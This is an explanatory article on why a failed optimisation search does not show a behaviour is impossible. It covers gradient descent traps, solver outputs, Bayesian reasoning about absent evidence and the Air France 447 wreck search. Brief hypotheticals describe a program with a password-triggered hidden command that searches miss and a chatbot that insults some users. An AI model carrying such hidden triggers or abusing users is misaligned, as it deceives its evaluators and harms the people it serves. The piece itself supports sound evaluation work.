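# Why failing to find a behaviour by optimisation does not show that the behaviour is impossible

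## What is a search by optimisation, and what can it return?

Optimisation means finding the values that make some quantity as small or as large as possible. It is mostly used for practical tasks, such as planning delivery routes or shaping an aircraft wing, but researchers also use it to test whether a behaviour is possible. An engineer may want to know whether any weather makes a control program fail. A computer scientist may ask whether a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights) can perform some task with any choice of weights. The computer tries one candidate after another, scores each of them and uses the scores to choose what to try next. A candidate that shows the behaviour proves that it is possible, but if the search finds none, the behaviour may be impossible, or the search may have missed it.

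### From "can it?" to "is there?"

A computer cannot search on a question as loose as "can this system do X?". Somebody first has to fix a *search space*, the set of candidates that the search may try. Next comes an *objective*, also called a loss or a cost: a number, computed for each candidate, that measures how far the candidate is from showing the behaviour. The *success threshold* is the value of the objective at or below which the behaviour counts as found. With S for the search space, L for the objective and τ for the threshold, the question becomes:

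Is there an x in S with L(x) ≤ τ?

A *witness* is a candidate that shows the behaviour and that anyone can check. A search that ends without a witness has a *null result*.

The candidates may be inputs. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods for finding failures in software-controlled machines such as cars and aircraft. One of its examples is a collision-avoidance rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same moment. A candidate is a sequence of disturbances, such as gusts of wind, and a simulator computes the resulting flight paths. At each moment the computer takes the larger of two numbers, the horizontal distance minus 500 and the vertical distance minus 100. The objective is the smallest value that this quantity reaches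 during the flight. If the aircraft are 620 feet apart horizontally and 40 feet vertically at the worst moment, the two numbers are 120 and −60, so the objective is 120 and the rule holds. If they are 450 and 80 feet apart, the numbers are −50 and −20, and the objective of −20 shows a breach. Engineers call a disturbance that causes a breach a *counterexample*, and a single one is enough to prove that the system violates its specification, according to *D4+* (2025), a paper on dangerous driving manoeuvres. The graded score matters most when failures are rare, because trying disturbances at random would then take too long. The score shows how close each flight came to a breach, which gives the search a direction.

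A search can also look for a network's weights. For example, a small network should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. With two units in its middle layer, it has nine adjustable numbers, so each candidate is a list of nine numbers. The objective can be the sum of the squared errors over the four possible input pairs, and the search succeeds if this sum falls below a threshold of 0.2. No single error can then exceed 0.45, so rounding the output always gives the right answer. This threshold is stricter than the behaviour requires, because four errors of 0.4 have squares that add up to 0.64, yet all four outputs round correctly. The search will therefore never accept a network that gets an answer wrong, but it can reject one that gets them all right. Corso and colleagues rule out this mismatch by requiring an objective that falls below the threshold exactly when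 the failure being searched for occurs.

The candidates may also be the parameters of a scientific model. A simple epidemic model has an infection rate and a recovery rate, and each pair of rates gives a curve of weekly cases. The objective is the sum of squared differences between that curve and the reported cases, and the threshold is the largest sum that reporting errors could plausibly produce. A witness is a pair of rates with which the model reproduces the outbreak.

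### Gradient descent

The standard search in machine learning is gradient descent, which goes as follows.

1. Choose a starting point x, often at random.
2. Compute the slope of the objective there. For a candidate made of many numbers this is the gradient, ∇L(x), which gives for each number how fast the objective rises when that number rises a little.
3. Move against the slope: the new candidate is x − η∇L(x), where η is the step size.
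4. Repeat from the new candidate.
5. Stop when the objective reaches the threshold, when further steps change almost nothing, or when the time runs out.

Suppose the candidate is a single number x, the objective is L(x) = 3x⁴ + 4x³ − 12x² + 32, and the threshold is 1. The slope at x is 12x(x − 1)(x + 2). If the search starts at x = 2, the objective is 64 and the slope is 96, so a step size of 0.01 moves x down by 0.96, to 1.04. The slope there is only about 1.5, so the moves become tiny and x settles at 1, where the objective is 27, far above the threshold. If the search starts at x = −1 instead, it passes through −1.24, −1.49 and −1.72 and reaches −1.88 on the fourth step. The objective there is about 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the search has found a witness.

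This objective has two valleys, with floors at x = 1 and x = −2 and a ridge between them at x = 0. A surface that can have several separate valleys is called a *nonconvex landscape*, and going downhill on it may not lead to the lowest point. The floor at x = 1 is a *local minimum*, a point lower than everything near it, but the lowest point overall is at x = −2. A search *converges* when it settles at a point where further steps change almost nothing. The run from x = 2 converged at x = 1, so it missed the lowest point.

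A minimum's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which a given search ends at that minimum. The basin depends on both the surface and the step size. For example, the slope at x = 3 is 360, so the first step of 3.6 carries the search over the ridge to −0.6, from where it descends to a witness. A *restart* is a new run of the same search from a new starting point, and n is the number of restarts. A search's *budget* is the steps, restarts, computing time or money it may use.

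Some searches don't use gradients. *D4+* rules out gradient methods for objectives like the one in the aircraft example, because they have no usable gradient. The searches it describes instead run a simulation, compute the objective's value and choose the next input by some other rule. Corso and colleagues don't rule out gradient methods entirely, because researchers have built smooth approximations to such objectives. Both kinds of search evaluate only a sample of the candidates.

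### Three verdicts

A question about whether something exists can have three answers: an example, a proof that there is none, or "unknown". Logic solvers report these answers explicitly. cvc5's *SMT Solver Outputs* explains what the cvc5 solver reports when it checks whether any assignment of values makes a logical formula true. "Sat" means that some assignment does, and the user can ask for the values. "Unsat" means that none does, and cvc5 can supply a proof that can be checked independently. "Unknown" can mean that the solver's procedure is incomplete for that class of problem, or that the solver hit a resource limit before it had an answer.

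Proving that a behaviour is absent takes much more work than proving that it is present. To prove presence, anyone can feed a witness into the system and see what happens, without trusting the search that produced it. (A witness from a simulator proves something about the simulated system, and the real one needs its own trial.) Proving absence means ruling out every candidate in the search space, including all those that nobody tried. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) gives the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. It has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test therefore covers a negligible fraction of them. A tester can prove absence when there are few enough inputs to try every one, so Dijkstra's conclusion that testing can show the presence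 of bugs but never their absence is a little too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* discusses this exception.

Trying every candidate is even less practical when the candidates are continuous numbers. *Why optimization is difficult*, a tutorial for the optimisation library optimagic, considers trying every combination of 100 values for each of ten parameters. At one second per trial, 1,000 processor cores would need about 3 billion years, and the values between those 100 would still be untested.

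A few behaviours have no such witness even when they occur. Corso and colleagues distinguish a bad event, which one recorded run can show, from a good event never happening. For example, showing that a program will never finish requires an argument, because no finite recording can show it.

Gradient descent is a local search, which moves step by step from one candidate to another nearby. Such a search can return a witness or "unknown", but not a proof that no witness exists. Suppose a second landscape agrees with the one above for every x greater than 0 but stays above 27 everywhere to the left. The original contains a witness, but the altered version does not. A run from x = 2 with the same small steps tries the same candidates and prints the same values in both, so we cannot tell from its log which landscape it searched. Restarts improve the odds of hitting the left-hand valley if it exists,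 but after any finite number of them, a narrower valley could still lie between the points tried. The same limit applies to tests of control systems. *Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017) acknowledges that most solvers in that field rely on stochastic guesses, so their failure does not prove that the property holds for every input. A *complete method*, which given enough time either finds a witness or proves that there is none, has to use the structure of the problem as well as the scores of the candidates it tries.

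### Null results with and without convergence

A search can fail because it settled in the wrong place or stopped too early, and some software prints a different message for each. Ipopt, a solver for nonlinear problems, looks for points that satisfy a set of constraints. When it has difficulty finding one, its objective becomes minimising the total constraint violation, with a threshold of zero (within a small tolerance). If it settles at a point that still violates the constraints, it can print "Converged to a point of local infeasibility. Problem may be infeasible." If it runs out of iterations, it prints "Maximum Number of Iterations Exceeded." Neither message proves that the constraints are impossible to satisfy, because even the first describes only the area around the point where the search settled.

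A local solver can report that a problem is infeasible even when a solution exists. Ipopt's documentation says that the algorithm may simply be stuck when it gives this message, and advises users who believe there is a solution to try a different starting point. *Feasibility and infeasibility*, part of Artelys' manual for the solver Knitro, explains that even if a model has a solution, a local solver can converge to a point where every small move makes the constraint violation worse. Only a global solver can avoid this. When the constraints are linear, however, the message "the problem is infeasible" is probably trustworthy, according to *EXIT conditions*, a page of solver documentation from Stanford University. With linear constraints, any local minimum of the total violation is also the global minimum. The conclusion that no solution exists therefore depends on this property as well as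 on the solver's convergence.

An optimisation can even end with a success message without improving on its starting point. The optimagic tutorial minimises the sum of the squares of five numbers, which has its lowest value, 0, where all five are 0. It then changes the function by rounding each number to two decimals before squaring, so the value changes in steps instead of smoothly. The slope at the starting point is now zero. The algorithm stopped after 0 iterations with the objective still at 30.0, and the printed message said it had "terminated successfully".

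A run that uses up its budget before converging is inconclusive for a different reason. With a budget of only two steps, the earlier run from x = −1 stops at −1.49 with an objective of 6.8, and two more steps would have reached a witness. But an objective that is still falling may instead level off above the threshold, and the values so far may not be enough to tell which will happen. An unconverged run needs more steps, while a converged one needs a restart from a different point, but the verdict in both cases is "unknown".

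### Four claims that a null result can suggest

People who report a null result often slide between claims of very different strength.

| Claim | What it is about | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| This run did not find it | One search, now over | The log of the run |
| This method is unlikely to find it | The method, applied to this kind of problem | Trials on cases that contain a known witness |
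| The system rarely does it in use | The system under ordinary conditions | Records of use, or an estimate of the rate |
| The system cannot do it | Every candidate in the search space | A *certificate of impossibility*: a checkable proof that no candidate shows the behaviour |

The claim about the method is about its *detection probability*, q, which is the chance that the whole search finds a witness if one exists. The chance for a single restart is p.

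Imagine a program with a hidden command that runs only when someone enters one particular password of twelve lower-case letters. There are about 95 quadrillion such passwords, and the program refuses every wrong one in the same way, so the objective is flat and gives the search no direction. Suppose a search fails, the same method would almost certainly fail again, and ordinary users never trigger the command. The program can still run it, as anyone who knows the password could show in one attempt. If no input in the search space could trigger the command, all three claims would be true, at least for users who stay within that space, but the three claims together do not show that triggering it is impossible.

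How rare a behaviour is in use does not determine how hard it is to find by search. A chatbot might insult one Portuguese-speaking user in ten while a search over English prompts finds nothing. Corso and colleagues therefore treat estimating the failure rate as a separate task. They define the failure probability as the probability that a disturbance, drawn according to how likely each is to occur, causes a failure. A failure that occurs once in a billion flights still has a witness, namely a disturbance that causes it. Corso and colleagues say that engineers consider a system safe if adequate exploration finds no failure, or if the failure probability is below an acceptable level. Both rules are workable for deciding whether to put a product into service, but neither proves the system safe against all disturbances. Such proof is the aim of formal verification, which Corso and colleagues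 leave outside their survey.

Even a proof covers only the search space. If an engineer proves that no wind below 40 knots brings the two aircraft too close together, a 60-knot wind could still do so.

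## When is failing to find something evidence that it does not exist?

A null result can be evidence that a behaviour is impossible, although it does not prove it. Several philosophers have examined the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", and they agree that, taken literally, it is wrong whenever the search had some chance of succeeding. They disagree about how much evidence a failed search provides, and about whether it has any scientific value when nobody can say how good the search was.

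### Where the slogan comes from

In the 1890s, geologists argued about how foreign boulders had reached England. Henry Howorth doubted that an ice sheet had carried them, partly because nobody had found a moraine, the ridge of debris that a glacier leaves at its front edge. In *absence of evidence*, a post to a mailing list on the history of words, Goranson (2014) traces the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to a reply that Thomas Sheppard published in December 1895. Sheppard wrote that there could have been an ice sheet even if no moraine existed, and he credited the slogan to another geologist, Dugald Bell.

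Bell was still willing to treat a lack of traces as evidence of absence when he would have expected to find many. In 1897 he argued that the sea had not covered the land in question, because a sea at that height would have left traces all over the country and geologists had found very few.

The slogan later spread well beyond geology. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives two well-known examples of its use. The astronomer Carl Sagan used it against people who concluded that there was no intelligent life on other planets because nobody had found any. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, used it in June 2002 about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

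### Looking without finding

The philosopher Elliott Sober tested the slogan in 2009 with the Law of Likelihood. Under this law, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first than under the second. The strength of the evidence is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

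Sober's main example is a search for fossils. If two living species share an ancestor, there were probably once animals intermediate in form between them, and finding a fossil of one would support the shared ancestry. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a reply to Sober, restates his argument in one line. Let e be the finding of such a fossil and h the hypothesis it supports. Then

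P(e | h) > P(e | not h) exactly when P(not e | h) < P(not e | not h).

The two halves are equivalent because the probabilities of finding and not finding the fossil add up to 1 whether or not h is true. If finding it is more likely when h is true, not finding it is more likely when h is false. So if finding the fossil would have supported h, failing to find it is at least slight evidence against h.

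A failed search can be very weak evidence of absence. Suppose that an intermediate animal, if it existed, had a one in a thousand chance of leaving a fossil that the expedition would find. The expedition would then fail with probability 0.999 if the animal existed and with probability 1 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.001, so the failure is almost no evidence that the animal did not exist. Strevens explains that Sober charitably reads the slogan as claiming that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence.

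Sober's argument applies only to people who looked. Strevens likewise excludes an expedition that has not yet reported, or one whose truck broke down on the way to the fossil fields. In both cases there is no evidence of the animal, but nobody has learned anything about whether it existed. Stephens gives the probabilistic reason, using the example of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. A person who never looks outside has the same tiny chance of seeing tracks whether or not a bear came by, so seeing none favours neither hypothesis. Similarly, a computer search that crashed before its first step gives no evidence about whether the behaviour is possible.

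### What the philosophers disagree about

In *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that in probability theory, absence of evidence is *always* evidence of absence, which is the position that sounds most opposed to the slogan. He reasons that the present probability of a hypothesis is a weighted average of its probability after a positive observation and its probability after a negative one. So if a positive result would raise the probability, a negative result must lower it.

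Yudkowsky applies this to testimony that the California politician Earl Warren gave to a congressional hearing in February 1942. A questioner pointed out that Japanese-Americans had so far committed no sabotage. Warren answered that this was the most ominous sign, because it convinced him that they were waiting for a coordinated attack. A secret group might hold back, but an absence of sabotage is still more likely if no such group exists. The absence should therefore have made Warren less confident that there was a group, though it could reasonably have made him think that any group that did exist was patient. Similarly, a failed computer search makes it less likely that a witness exists, and more likely that any witness that does exist is hard to find.

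Stephens reaches Yudkowsky's conclusion but spells out the assumptions.

- The searcher is not already certain that the thing exists.
- The sign is more likely to appear if the thing exists than if it doesn't.
- The searcher takes everything already known into account.

The last assumption can change the conclusion. Suppose a friend at the cabin always covers up bear tracks. Clean snow is then equally likely with or without a bear, so it is not evidence that the bear stayed away. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's "always", because he claims only that a negative result is evidence if a positive one would have been. Yudkowsky and Stephens both accept that failing to find something does not prove it is absent, and Stephens says his argument does not establish how much the probability changes.

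Strevens accepts Sober's mathematics but questions how strong the evidence is. He distinguishes between having some reason to believe a hypothesis and having *objective evidence* for it. Evidence is objective, in his sense, to the extent that investigators can agree on the probabilities that determine its strength. Everyone agrees that an expedition will find no fossil of an animal that never existed. The chance of finding no fossil of an animal that did exist is harder to agree on, since it depends on where the animal lived, how it died, how its remains might have survived and where the expedition dug. Two scientists can estimate that chance so differently that one concludes the animal probably never existed and the other that the expedition did not look hard enough. The failed dig does not settle their disagreement. Strevens therefore suggests reading the slogan as "absence of evidence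 is not *scientific* evidence of absence".

A successful search is conclusive, however unlikely it was to succeed. One real fossil proves that an animal existed, because the chance of finding such a fossil would be zero if the animal had never existed. Likewise, one example of a behaviour (a witness) found by a computer search proves that the behaviour is possible.

Sober, Stephens, Yudkowsky and Strevens all agree that a genuine search that fails counts at least slightly against existence. They disagree about whether it can count as scientific evidence when its strength depends on a number that people have to guess. Strevens admits that, on his reading, no amount of fruitless searching would ever be scientific evidence against existence unless the search covered every possibility. He calls this doctrine rather extreme and says it may go a little too far.

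Strevens's objection goes too far for many computer searches. Investigators who disagree about a search's exact chance of success may still agree on a minimum, which sets a lower limit on the strength of the evidence. They can also sometimes measure the chance by planting witnesses in test problems and counting how many the search finds. But the objection applies in full to a report that gives a null result and no reason to think that the search would have found a witness if one existed.

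### How far should a failure move a belief?

Strevens worries about the detection probability, q. Let P be the probability, before the search, that a witness exists. A null result can then occur either because no witness exists or because one exists and the search missed it.

1. A witness exists and the search misses it. This has probability P(1 − q).
2. There is no witness. This has probability 1 − P, and the search is then certain to fail.

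The probability that a witness exists, given that the search failed, is the first number divided by the sum of the two:

P(exists | search failed) = P(1 − q) / (P(1 − q) + 1 − P)

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability after an observation. Suppose 100 of 200 problems have a witness, and a search has q = 0.9. The search finds 90 of the witnesses and misses 10. It also fails on the 100 problems that have none. A witness exists in 10 of these 110 failures, so a failure lowers the probability that a witness exists from 0.5 to about 0.09.

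With q = 0.1, the search would miss 90 witnesses, and the probability would fall only to 0.47. With q = 0, it would stay at 0.5. The effect of a failure also depends on the starting probability.

| Detection probability q | Starting from P = 0.1 | Starting from P = 0.5 | Starting from P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
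| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If somebody is 90% sure that a witness exists, and a good search with a 90% chance of finding one fails, they should still think there is about a 47% chance that one exists. Unless the probability was zero to begin with, a failed search brings it to zero only if q, the chance of finding a witness when one exists, is 1. A search has q = 1 if it tries every candidate, or if it uses a complete method and runs it to the end.

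The rule is easier to apply mentally in odds form. The odds are the probability that a witness exists divided by the probability that none does, and a failed search multiplies them by 1 − q. If q = 0.9, a failure cuts any starting odds to a tenth. Suppose two investigators both start with a probability of 0.5 that a witness exists, but one puts q at 0.6 and the other at 0.95. A failure lowers the first investigator's probability to 0.29 and the second's to 0.05. They still disagree, but both accept that q is at least 0.6, and anyone who starts at 0.5 and accepts that minimum must end at 0.29 or lower.

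The value of q depends on the claim as well as on the search. For the chatbot that insults Portuguese-speaking users, q for a search over English prompts could be close to 1 for insults that English prompts trigger, but it is 0 for insults that only Portuguese prompts trigger. For the claim that *no* prompt triggers an insult, q is an average over both possibilities.

### Why repeating the search may not help

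Running a weak search many times can make up for its weakness if the runs are independent. If a witness exists and each run has a chance p of finding it, n independent runs find it with probability q = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.5, ten runs give q = 0.999. If all ten fail, an even chance that the witness exists falls to about one in a thousand.

The calculation assumes that p is known. Suppose instead that, when a witness exists, there is an even chance that the method can never find it. If the method can find it, each run does so half the time. Imagine 400 problems: 200 have no witness, 100 have one that the method cannot find, and 100 have one that it can. The first run finds 50 of the 100 findable witnesses, the second finds 25 more, and after ten runs only about 0.1 of a witness remains unfound. The 100 witnesses that the method cannot find also remain, so a witness exists in about 100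 of the 300 problems where ten runs have failed.

| Failed runs | Probability that a witness exists, if the method is certainly not blind | The same, with an even chance that the method is blind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.33 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.33 |

However many more runs fail, the probability that a witness exists never falls below one third. Each failure is evidence that there is no witness, but also that the method cannot find one. After ten failures, if a witness does exist, there is about a 99.9% chance that the method cannot find it, so an eleventh run would almost certainly fail too.

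With b for the chance that the method is blind when a witness exists, the lowest probability that repetition can reach is

Pb / (Pb + 1 − P)

If P starts at 0.5, repeated failures cannot lower it below about 0.09 when there is a 10% chance that the method is blind to the witness, or below about 0.01 when that chance is 1%. To get from an even chance to 1% by repetition alone, a researcher has to be 99% sure that the method could find the witness, and more computing time does not justify that confidence.

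A search can fail for ordinary reasons even when the behaviour exists. A bug in the objective code may give every example of the behaviour a bad score, or the search may cover only part of the space that the claim is about. On the rounded function in the optimagic tutorial, nearly every restart of gradient descent would stop where it began. A thousand restarts would share this defect, so counting them as a thousand independent attempts would greatly overstate the evidence.

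Trying a different method can help much more than rerunning the first. Suppose 300 problems remain after many failed runs, and 100 of them have witnesses that the first method cannot find. A second method that finds nine in ten of those witnesses leaves 10 unfound. If the second method also fails on a problem, the probability that the problem has a witness drops from 0.33 to 10 in 210, or about 0.05. A single run of the second method therefore lowers the probability more than any number of extra runs of the first. This works only if the second method does not share the first's defect, because two methods that use the same faulty objective can fail together.

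### The silent beacons of Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The BEA, the French bureau that investigates air accidents, calculated that the wreck had to lie within 40 nautical miles (74 kilometres) of the aircraft's last known position. Nobody doubted that the wreck existed, so each search tested whether it lay in a particular area. The same formula applies, with P as the probability that the wreck is in the area searched.

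The aircraft's two flight recorders each carried a beacon designed to emit sound signals under water. According to BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012), the rules required the beacons to transmit for at least 30 days, and the manufacturer expected about 40. From 10 June to 10 July, two ships towed underwater microphones deep below the surface to listen for the beacons, but picked up no signals.

Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) report in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* that the BEA next used sonar to search south of the last known position, in August 2009. The BEA chose that area because it suited the sonar and nobody had searched it before. In 2010 the search moved to a rectangle north and west of the last known position. Oceanographers had recommended the rectangle after tracing the drift of bodies and debris backwards, and had given it a 95% chance of containing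 the wreck. The search later moved to areas south and west of the rectangle. All these searches failed too. The silent beacons were thus only one reason for the delay, since the 2010 rectangle came from the drift calculations.

In July 2010 the BEA asked Stone and colleagues to combine all the evidence, including the failed searches, into a map of probabilities. They represented the wreck's possible location by 75,000 points drawn from a mixture of three distributions: one spread evenly over the circle, one based on nine earlier accidents and one based on the drift of the recovered bodies. For each failed search, they multiplied the weight of every point by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. Each failed search therefore lowered the weight of the places it had covered and raised the weight of the rest.

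To do this for the beacons, Stone and colleagues needed a detection probability. They calculated that the microphones had at least a 0.9 chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 metres. They used the lower bound, 0.9, because past searches had shown that estimates from manufacturers and operators tend to be too optimistic. They also allowed for the possibility that the crash had destroyed the beacons. Data from earlier accidents suggested that a single beacon survives with probability 0.8. The chance of hearing at least one was therefore 0.92 if the two beacons survived or failed independently, and 0.72 if they were mounted so close together that they would survive or fail as a pair. They gave the second case three times the weight of the first, for an overall probability of 0.77.

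If the listening area had started with an even chance of containing the wreck, hearing nothing in a search with q = 0.77 would have lowered that chance to 0.19. Treating the silence as proof that the wreck was elsewhere would have meant wrongly lowering it to zero.

Stone and colleagues made a similar allowance for the search of the sea surface, where aircraft and ships had found no debris for almost six days. Such a long failure was unlikely on their assumptions, so they put the chance that the search had been ineffective for some unknown reason at 0.7. This meant the failure could cut the weight of any point by at most 30% before rescaling, however thoroughly the aircraft had covered it. They had more confidence in the sonar and gave it a detection probability of 0.9, partly because it had picked up objects as small as oil drums.

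They still doubted the beacons, so they made a second map that assumed neither had worked. On that map, hearing nothing did not reduce the weight given to the listening area.

The BEA used the first map to plan a new search, which began on 25 March 2011. The BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A330-203 registered F-GZCP and operated by Air France* records that the searchers found the wreck on 3 April, 3,900 metres down and about 6.5 nautical miles north of the last known position. The wreck lay inside the area where the ships had listened in 2009, and in a high-probability part of the second map. The BEA recovered one recorder with its beacon still attached, but the beacon produced no signal when investigators connected it to a fully charged battery. Stone and colleagues conclude that both beacons had probably failed.

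The statistician A. H. Welsh comments in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out the area already searched. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) confirms that the ships had covered the wreck's location and would very probably have heard working beacons. The estimate of the microphones' range may therefore have been sound. The search failed because every pass of the ships relied on the beacons emitting a signal.

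Stone and colleagues believe that using their approach in 2010 could have saved up to a year. One success is limited support for that, since many of their numbers were judgements and another team might have chosen different ones. They also say that they should have calculated the probabilities of beacon failure and wreck location together. In the blind-spot calculation, as they describe it, they multiplied the chance of having missed the wreck at a given point by 0.23 for each ship's path that came within range, so two silent passes would reduce it to 0.05. But dead beacons are silent on every pass. On their own survival figures, the chance that both beacons were dead was 0.16, so no number of passes should have reduced the chance of missing the wreck below that.

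## Why can gradient descent miss a solution that exists?

Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point, so a run can end in a valley that does not contain the solution. Even a run that starts in the right valley can fail if the slope vanishes, the steps are too long or too short, or the objective is misleading. Both cases assume that the solution is in the search space, since no search can find one outside it.

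### One false valley

Take the objective

L(x) = (x + 1)²((x − 1)² + 0.1)

with a success threshold of 0.01. The second factor is never below 0.1, so L is zero only at x = −1, and only points within about 0.05 of −1 are witnesses. The slope is

L′(x) = 2(x + 1)(2x² − 2x + 0.1)

which is zero at x = −1, x ≈ 0.053 and x ≈ 0.947. The point at 0.053 is the top of a ridge. The point at 0.947 is a local minimum with a loss of about 0.39, far above the threshold.

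Two runs with a step size of 0.01 start at x = 0.05 and x = 0.06, both with a loss of about 1.105. The slope at 0.05 is slightly positive, so the first run moves left and reaches the solution. The slope at 0.06 is slightly negative, so the second run moves right and converges at 0.947.

If the starts are spread evenly from −2 to 2, 51.3% of them lie to the left of the ridge and succeed. This share depends on where the researcher chooses to start. With starts spread from 0 to 2 it drops to 2.6%, and with starts from 0.1 to 2 it is zero, so even a thousand restarts in that range would all fail. Every start from 0.053 to about 5.07 ends at the false minimum, but some starts further out reach the solution. From x = 6, for example, the slope is so steep that the first step lands at −2.4, beyond both valleys, and the run then descends to the solution.

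### Many coordinates at once

The problem becomes much harder when a candidate consists of several numbers. Suppose the objective is L(x₁) + L(x₂) + … + L(x_d), with one term for each of d coordinates. The slope in each coordinate depends only on that coordinate, so gradient descent runs d separate searches. Each can settle at −1 or at 0.947, which gives 2ᵈ minima, and only the one with every coordinate at −1 is a solution. From a random start between −2 and 2 in every coordinate, gradient descent finds the solution with probability 0.513ᵈ.

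| Coordinates d | Minima | Chance that one run succeeds | Average loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.513 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.263 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.036 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.00127 | 1.90 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0000016 | 3.79 |

With 20 coordinates, the average loss falls from about 35 to 3.8 over a run. A typical run removes about nine-tenths of the loss but still leaves about ten coordinates in the wrong valley, so a large fall in the loss does not show that the search has nearly found a solution.

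Someone who knows that the objective is a sum can search each coordinate separately. That takes about two starts per coordinate, or 39 in all, whereas the joint search needs about 620,000 restarts on average. Most real objectives cannot be split up this way, and nobody knows how many minima they have.

### Traps in a heat engine

Local minima can lead to a wrong scientific conclusion. In *Learning the best thermoelectric nanoscale heat engines through evolving network topology*, Ashida and Sagawa (2019) looked for the best design of a tiny engine that turns a flow of heat into electric power. Their model engine has a few energy levels that can each hold one electron, and the electrons repel each other. A candidate design consists of the repulsion strengths and a voltage, which makes seven numbers for an engine with four levels. The objective is minus the power factor, which determines the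 most power the engine can deliver.

Ashida and Sagawa tried three standard local methods on the four-level engine: sequential quadratic programming, a quasi-Newton method and an interior-point method. All three use gradients, in more elaborate ways than plain gradient descent. Most runs ended in local minima. In the typical runs they show, the power factor was almost the same as in the best engine without repulsion. Ashida and Sagawa report that repulsion between electrons can raise the power factor by orders of magnitude, but anyone who had only these runs might have concluded that it does not help.

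They found better engines with *differential evolution*, which uses no gradients. It keeps a population of candidates, 14 of them for the seven-number problem. To make a new candidate, it takes one member and adds a multiple of the difference between two others. It then mixes the result with an existing member and keeps either the mixture or that member, whichever scores better. Adding the difference can move a candidate across a ridge in one step. On L, for example, members at 0.9, −1.1 and 0.8 can produce 0.9 + (−1.1 − 0.8) = −1.0, which is the solution.

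Ashida and Sagawa call the resulting engine the global optimum, but differential evolution cannot prove that. They also conjecture a rule that the most powerful engines follow, and their search results fit it for engines of up to nine levels. The engine shows that its power factor is possible in the model, but the claim that no engine does better still rests on a search that didn't find one.

Restarts help a search escape traps, but they use up the available computation. Dong, Eckman and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the Finite-Time Performance of Simulation-Optimization Algorithms*, ran several methods 30 times each on 15 problems in which a noisy simulation estimates the objective. One problem has two variables, 25 widely spaced local optima and a known best point. The local methods without restarts improved quickly and then stalled. A gradient search with random restarts found the best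 point only about half the time, and choosing points purely at random worked better. The gradient search restarted only when a descent had stopped making progress, so it had few chances to start in the right place.

### Places with no slope to follow

Where the objective is flat, the slope is zero, so gradient descent does not move. Allen, Lopez-Guevara and colleagues (2022) met this problem in *Physical Design using Differentiable Learned Simulators* when they designed tools to guide water. In one task, a tool made of jointed segments must catch water and hold it in a target region. Each candidate design is a list of joint angles. A neural network that imitates a physics simulator predicts where the water will go, and the search uses the slope of the score with respect to each angle.

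This worked well until the researchers let the search move the whole tool as well as bend it. The change often made no difference, but occasionally a step took the tool out of reach of the water. After that, no small change to the tool could affect the score, so the slope was zero and the search never recovered. Every good design from the smaller search space was still available in the larger one, so these runs missed designs that certainly existed. (Some image classifiers also give an attacker's search no useful slope, which has made them look harder to fool than they are.)

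A small slope can be as unhelpful as no slope if the objective is noisy. One of Dong and colleagues' test problems is to tune a controller with ten adjustable numbers. In its two-variable version, the objective has two plateaus, and the best point lies at the bottom of a narrow valley through one of them. On the plateaus, the random error in the simulation is larger than the slope, so the estimated downhill direction is mostly noise. Random search did better than every other method they tried.

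But random sampling does not always help. In another task, Allen and colleagues shaped a surface with 625 adjustable heights to steer a stream of water. A method that samples many candidates and concentrates on the best ones performed 30 to 85 times worse than gradient descent, despite extensive tuning.

The slope is also zero at a *saddle point*, where the objective rises in some directions and falls in others, as the ground does at a mountain pass. For example, a search for two numbers whose product is 1 can use the objective (xy − 1)². Many pairs work, such as x = 2 and y = 0.5. From x = 1 and y = −1, small steps move both numbers towards zero at the same rate, and the run settles at x = y = 0, where the objective is 1. Increasing both numbers together would lower the objective, but gradient descent stops because the slope there is zero.

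A random start is very unlikely to lead exactly to a saddle, but passing close to one slows the run. If the run starts at y = −0.99 instead of −1, it eventually escapes, but with a step size of 0.01 the objective is still about 1 after 100 steps, so a search limited to 100 steps would fail. Saddles can also greatly outnumber minima. For example, the sum of ten copies of L has zero slope wherever each coordinate is −1, 0.053 or 0.947. Of these 59,049 points, 1,024 are minima, one is a peak and 58,024 are saddles.

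### Steps of the wrong length

Steps that are too long can take a search out of the region that contains the solution. On L with a step size of 0.01, a run from x = 8 goes to −12, then to 60, then to −8,400, and never returns. Steps that are too short barely move the search. With a step size of 0.00001, a thousand steps from x = 0 move it by only 0.002, and the loss stays at about 1.1.

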